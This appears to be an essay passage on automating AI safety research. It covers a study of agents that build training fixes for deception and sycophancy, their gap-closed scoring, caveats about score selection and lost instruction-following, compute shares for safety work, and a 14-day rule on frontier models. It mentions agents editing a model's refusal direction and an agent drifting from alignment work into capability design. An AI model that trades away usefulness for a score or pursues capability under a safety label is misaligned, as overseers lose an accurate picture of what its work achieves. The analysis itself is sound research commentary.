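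Agents might also find a useful design without the publication, and without any theory of in-context learning. They could try thousands of small layers on recall tasks like those that guided H3 and Hyena. Secrecy would then delay capabilities only until the agents found the design, while alignment researchers outside the closed group would still have to work without the findings for as long as they stayed secret.

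*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that develop training methods to fix problems such as deception and sycophancy. The agents mostly followed the dominant literature. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98 per cent used the same basic approach, taken from an earlier paper. Having an AI judge reject proposals that weren't novel enough raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 out of 100 without reducing its performance on the main tests. Publication therefore probably still affects what agents try, but less than their default behaviour suggests.

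The same study is the best evidence that automation can speed up safety work. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. For each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

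A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall.

For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for ideas from human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes a lucky score more likely.

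The check on capabilities was fairly weak because it would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores also fell in all ten cases, so some of the safety gains may have come from making the models less useful.

Published research seemed to help the agents. They closed 29.4 per cent of the gap on sycophancy with the literature survey and 20.7 per cent without it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. The agents' methods for resisting jailbreaks included editing the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's activations that interpretability researchers had linked to refusing requests. Agents doing safety work can therefore use an interpretability finding soon after it appears, provided they have access to it.

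However, the agents depended on a score. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. An agent improving the hypothetical regression layer could measure its perplexity straight away. One working on the objective detector would need a large set of conversations in which people knew when the objective had changed. Producing that set would take work but seems feasible. For the optimiser locator, researchers could plant known optimisers in test networks, but nobody could say whether success on those would carry over to optimisers that arose naturally.

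AI could reverse the balance by speeding up capabilities work more than alignment work. Suppose dangerous capability is 12 months away and the remaining alignment work needs 10, so alignment finishes 2 months early. Suppose AI then doubles the speed of any work that has a clear score, which includes all the capabilities work but only half the alignment work. Dangerous capability now arrives in 6 months. Alignment takes 7.5 months, 2.5 for the half with a clear score and 5 for the rest, so it finishes 1.5 months too late. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a tool that makes alignment easier to measure may be more useful than another explanation of a small network.

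How companies divide their computing power also matters. Raj reports that safety received about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026, and about 12 per cent of the computing power used in the part of that research driven by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and regards computing power as an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on people. Even so, automation seems likely to speed up capabilities more than safety unless companies direct more of it towards safety.

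Anthropic has since adopted a small version of such a rule, which Amodei announced on 30 November, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Two weeks could be enough for useful work on problems with clear scores. In an early test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to raise a partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the finished model.

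The blog objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. In research on in-context learning, safety work would be very hard to separate from capabilities work. An agent could start the 14 days doing alignment research, tracing an optimiser inside a model, and finish with a design for a better layer.
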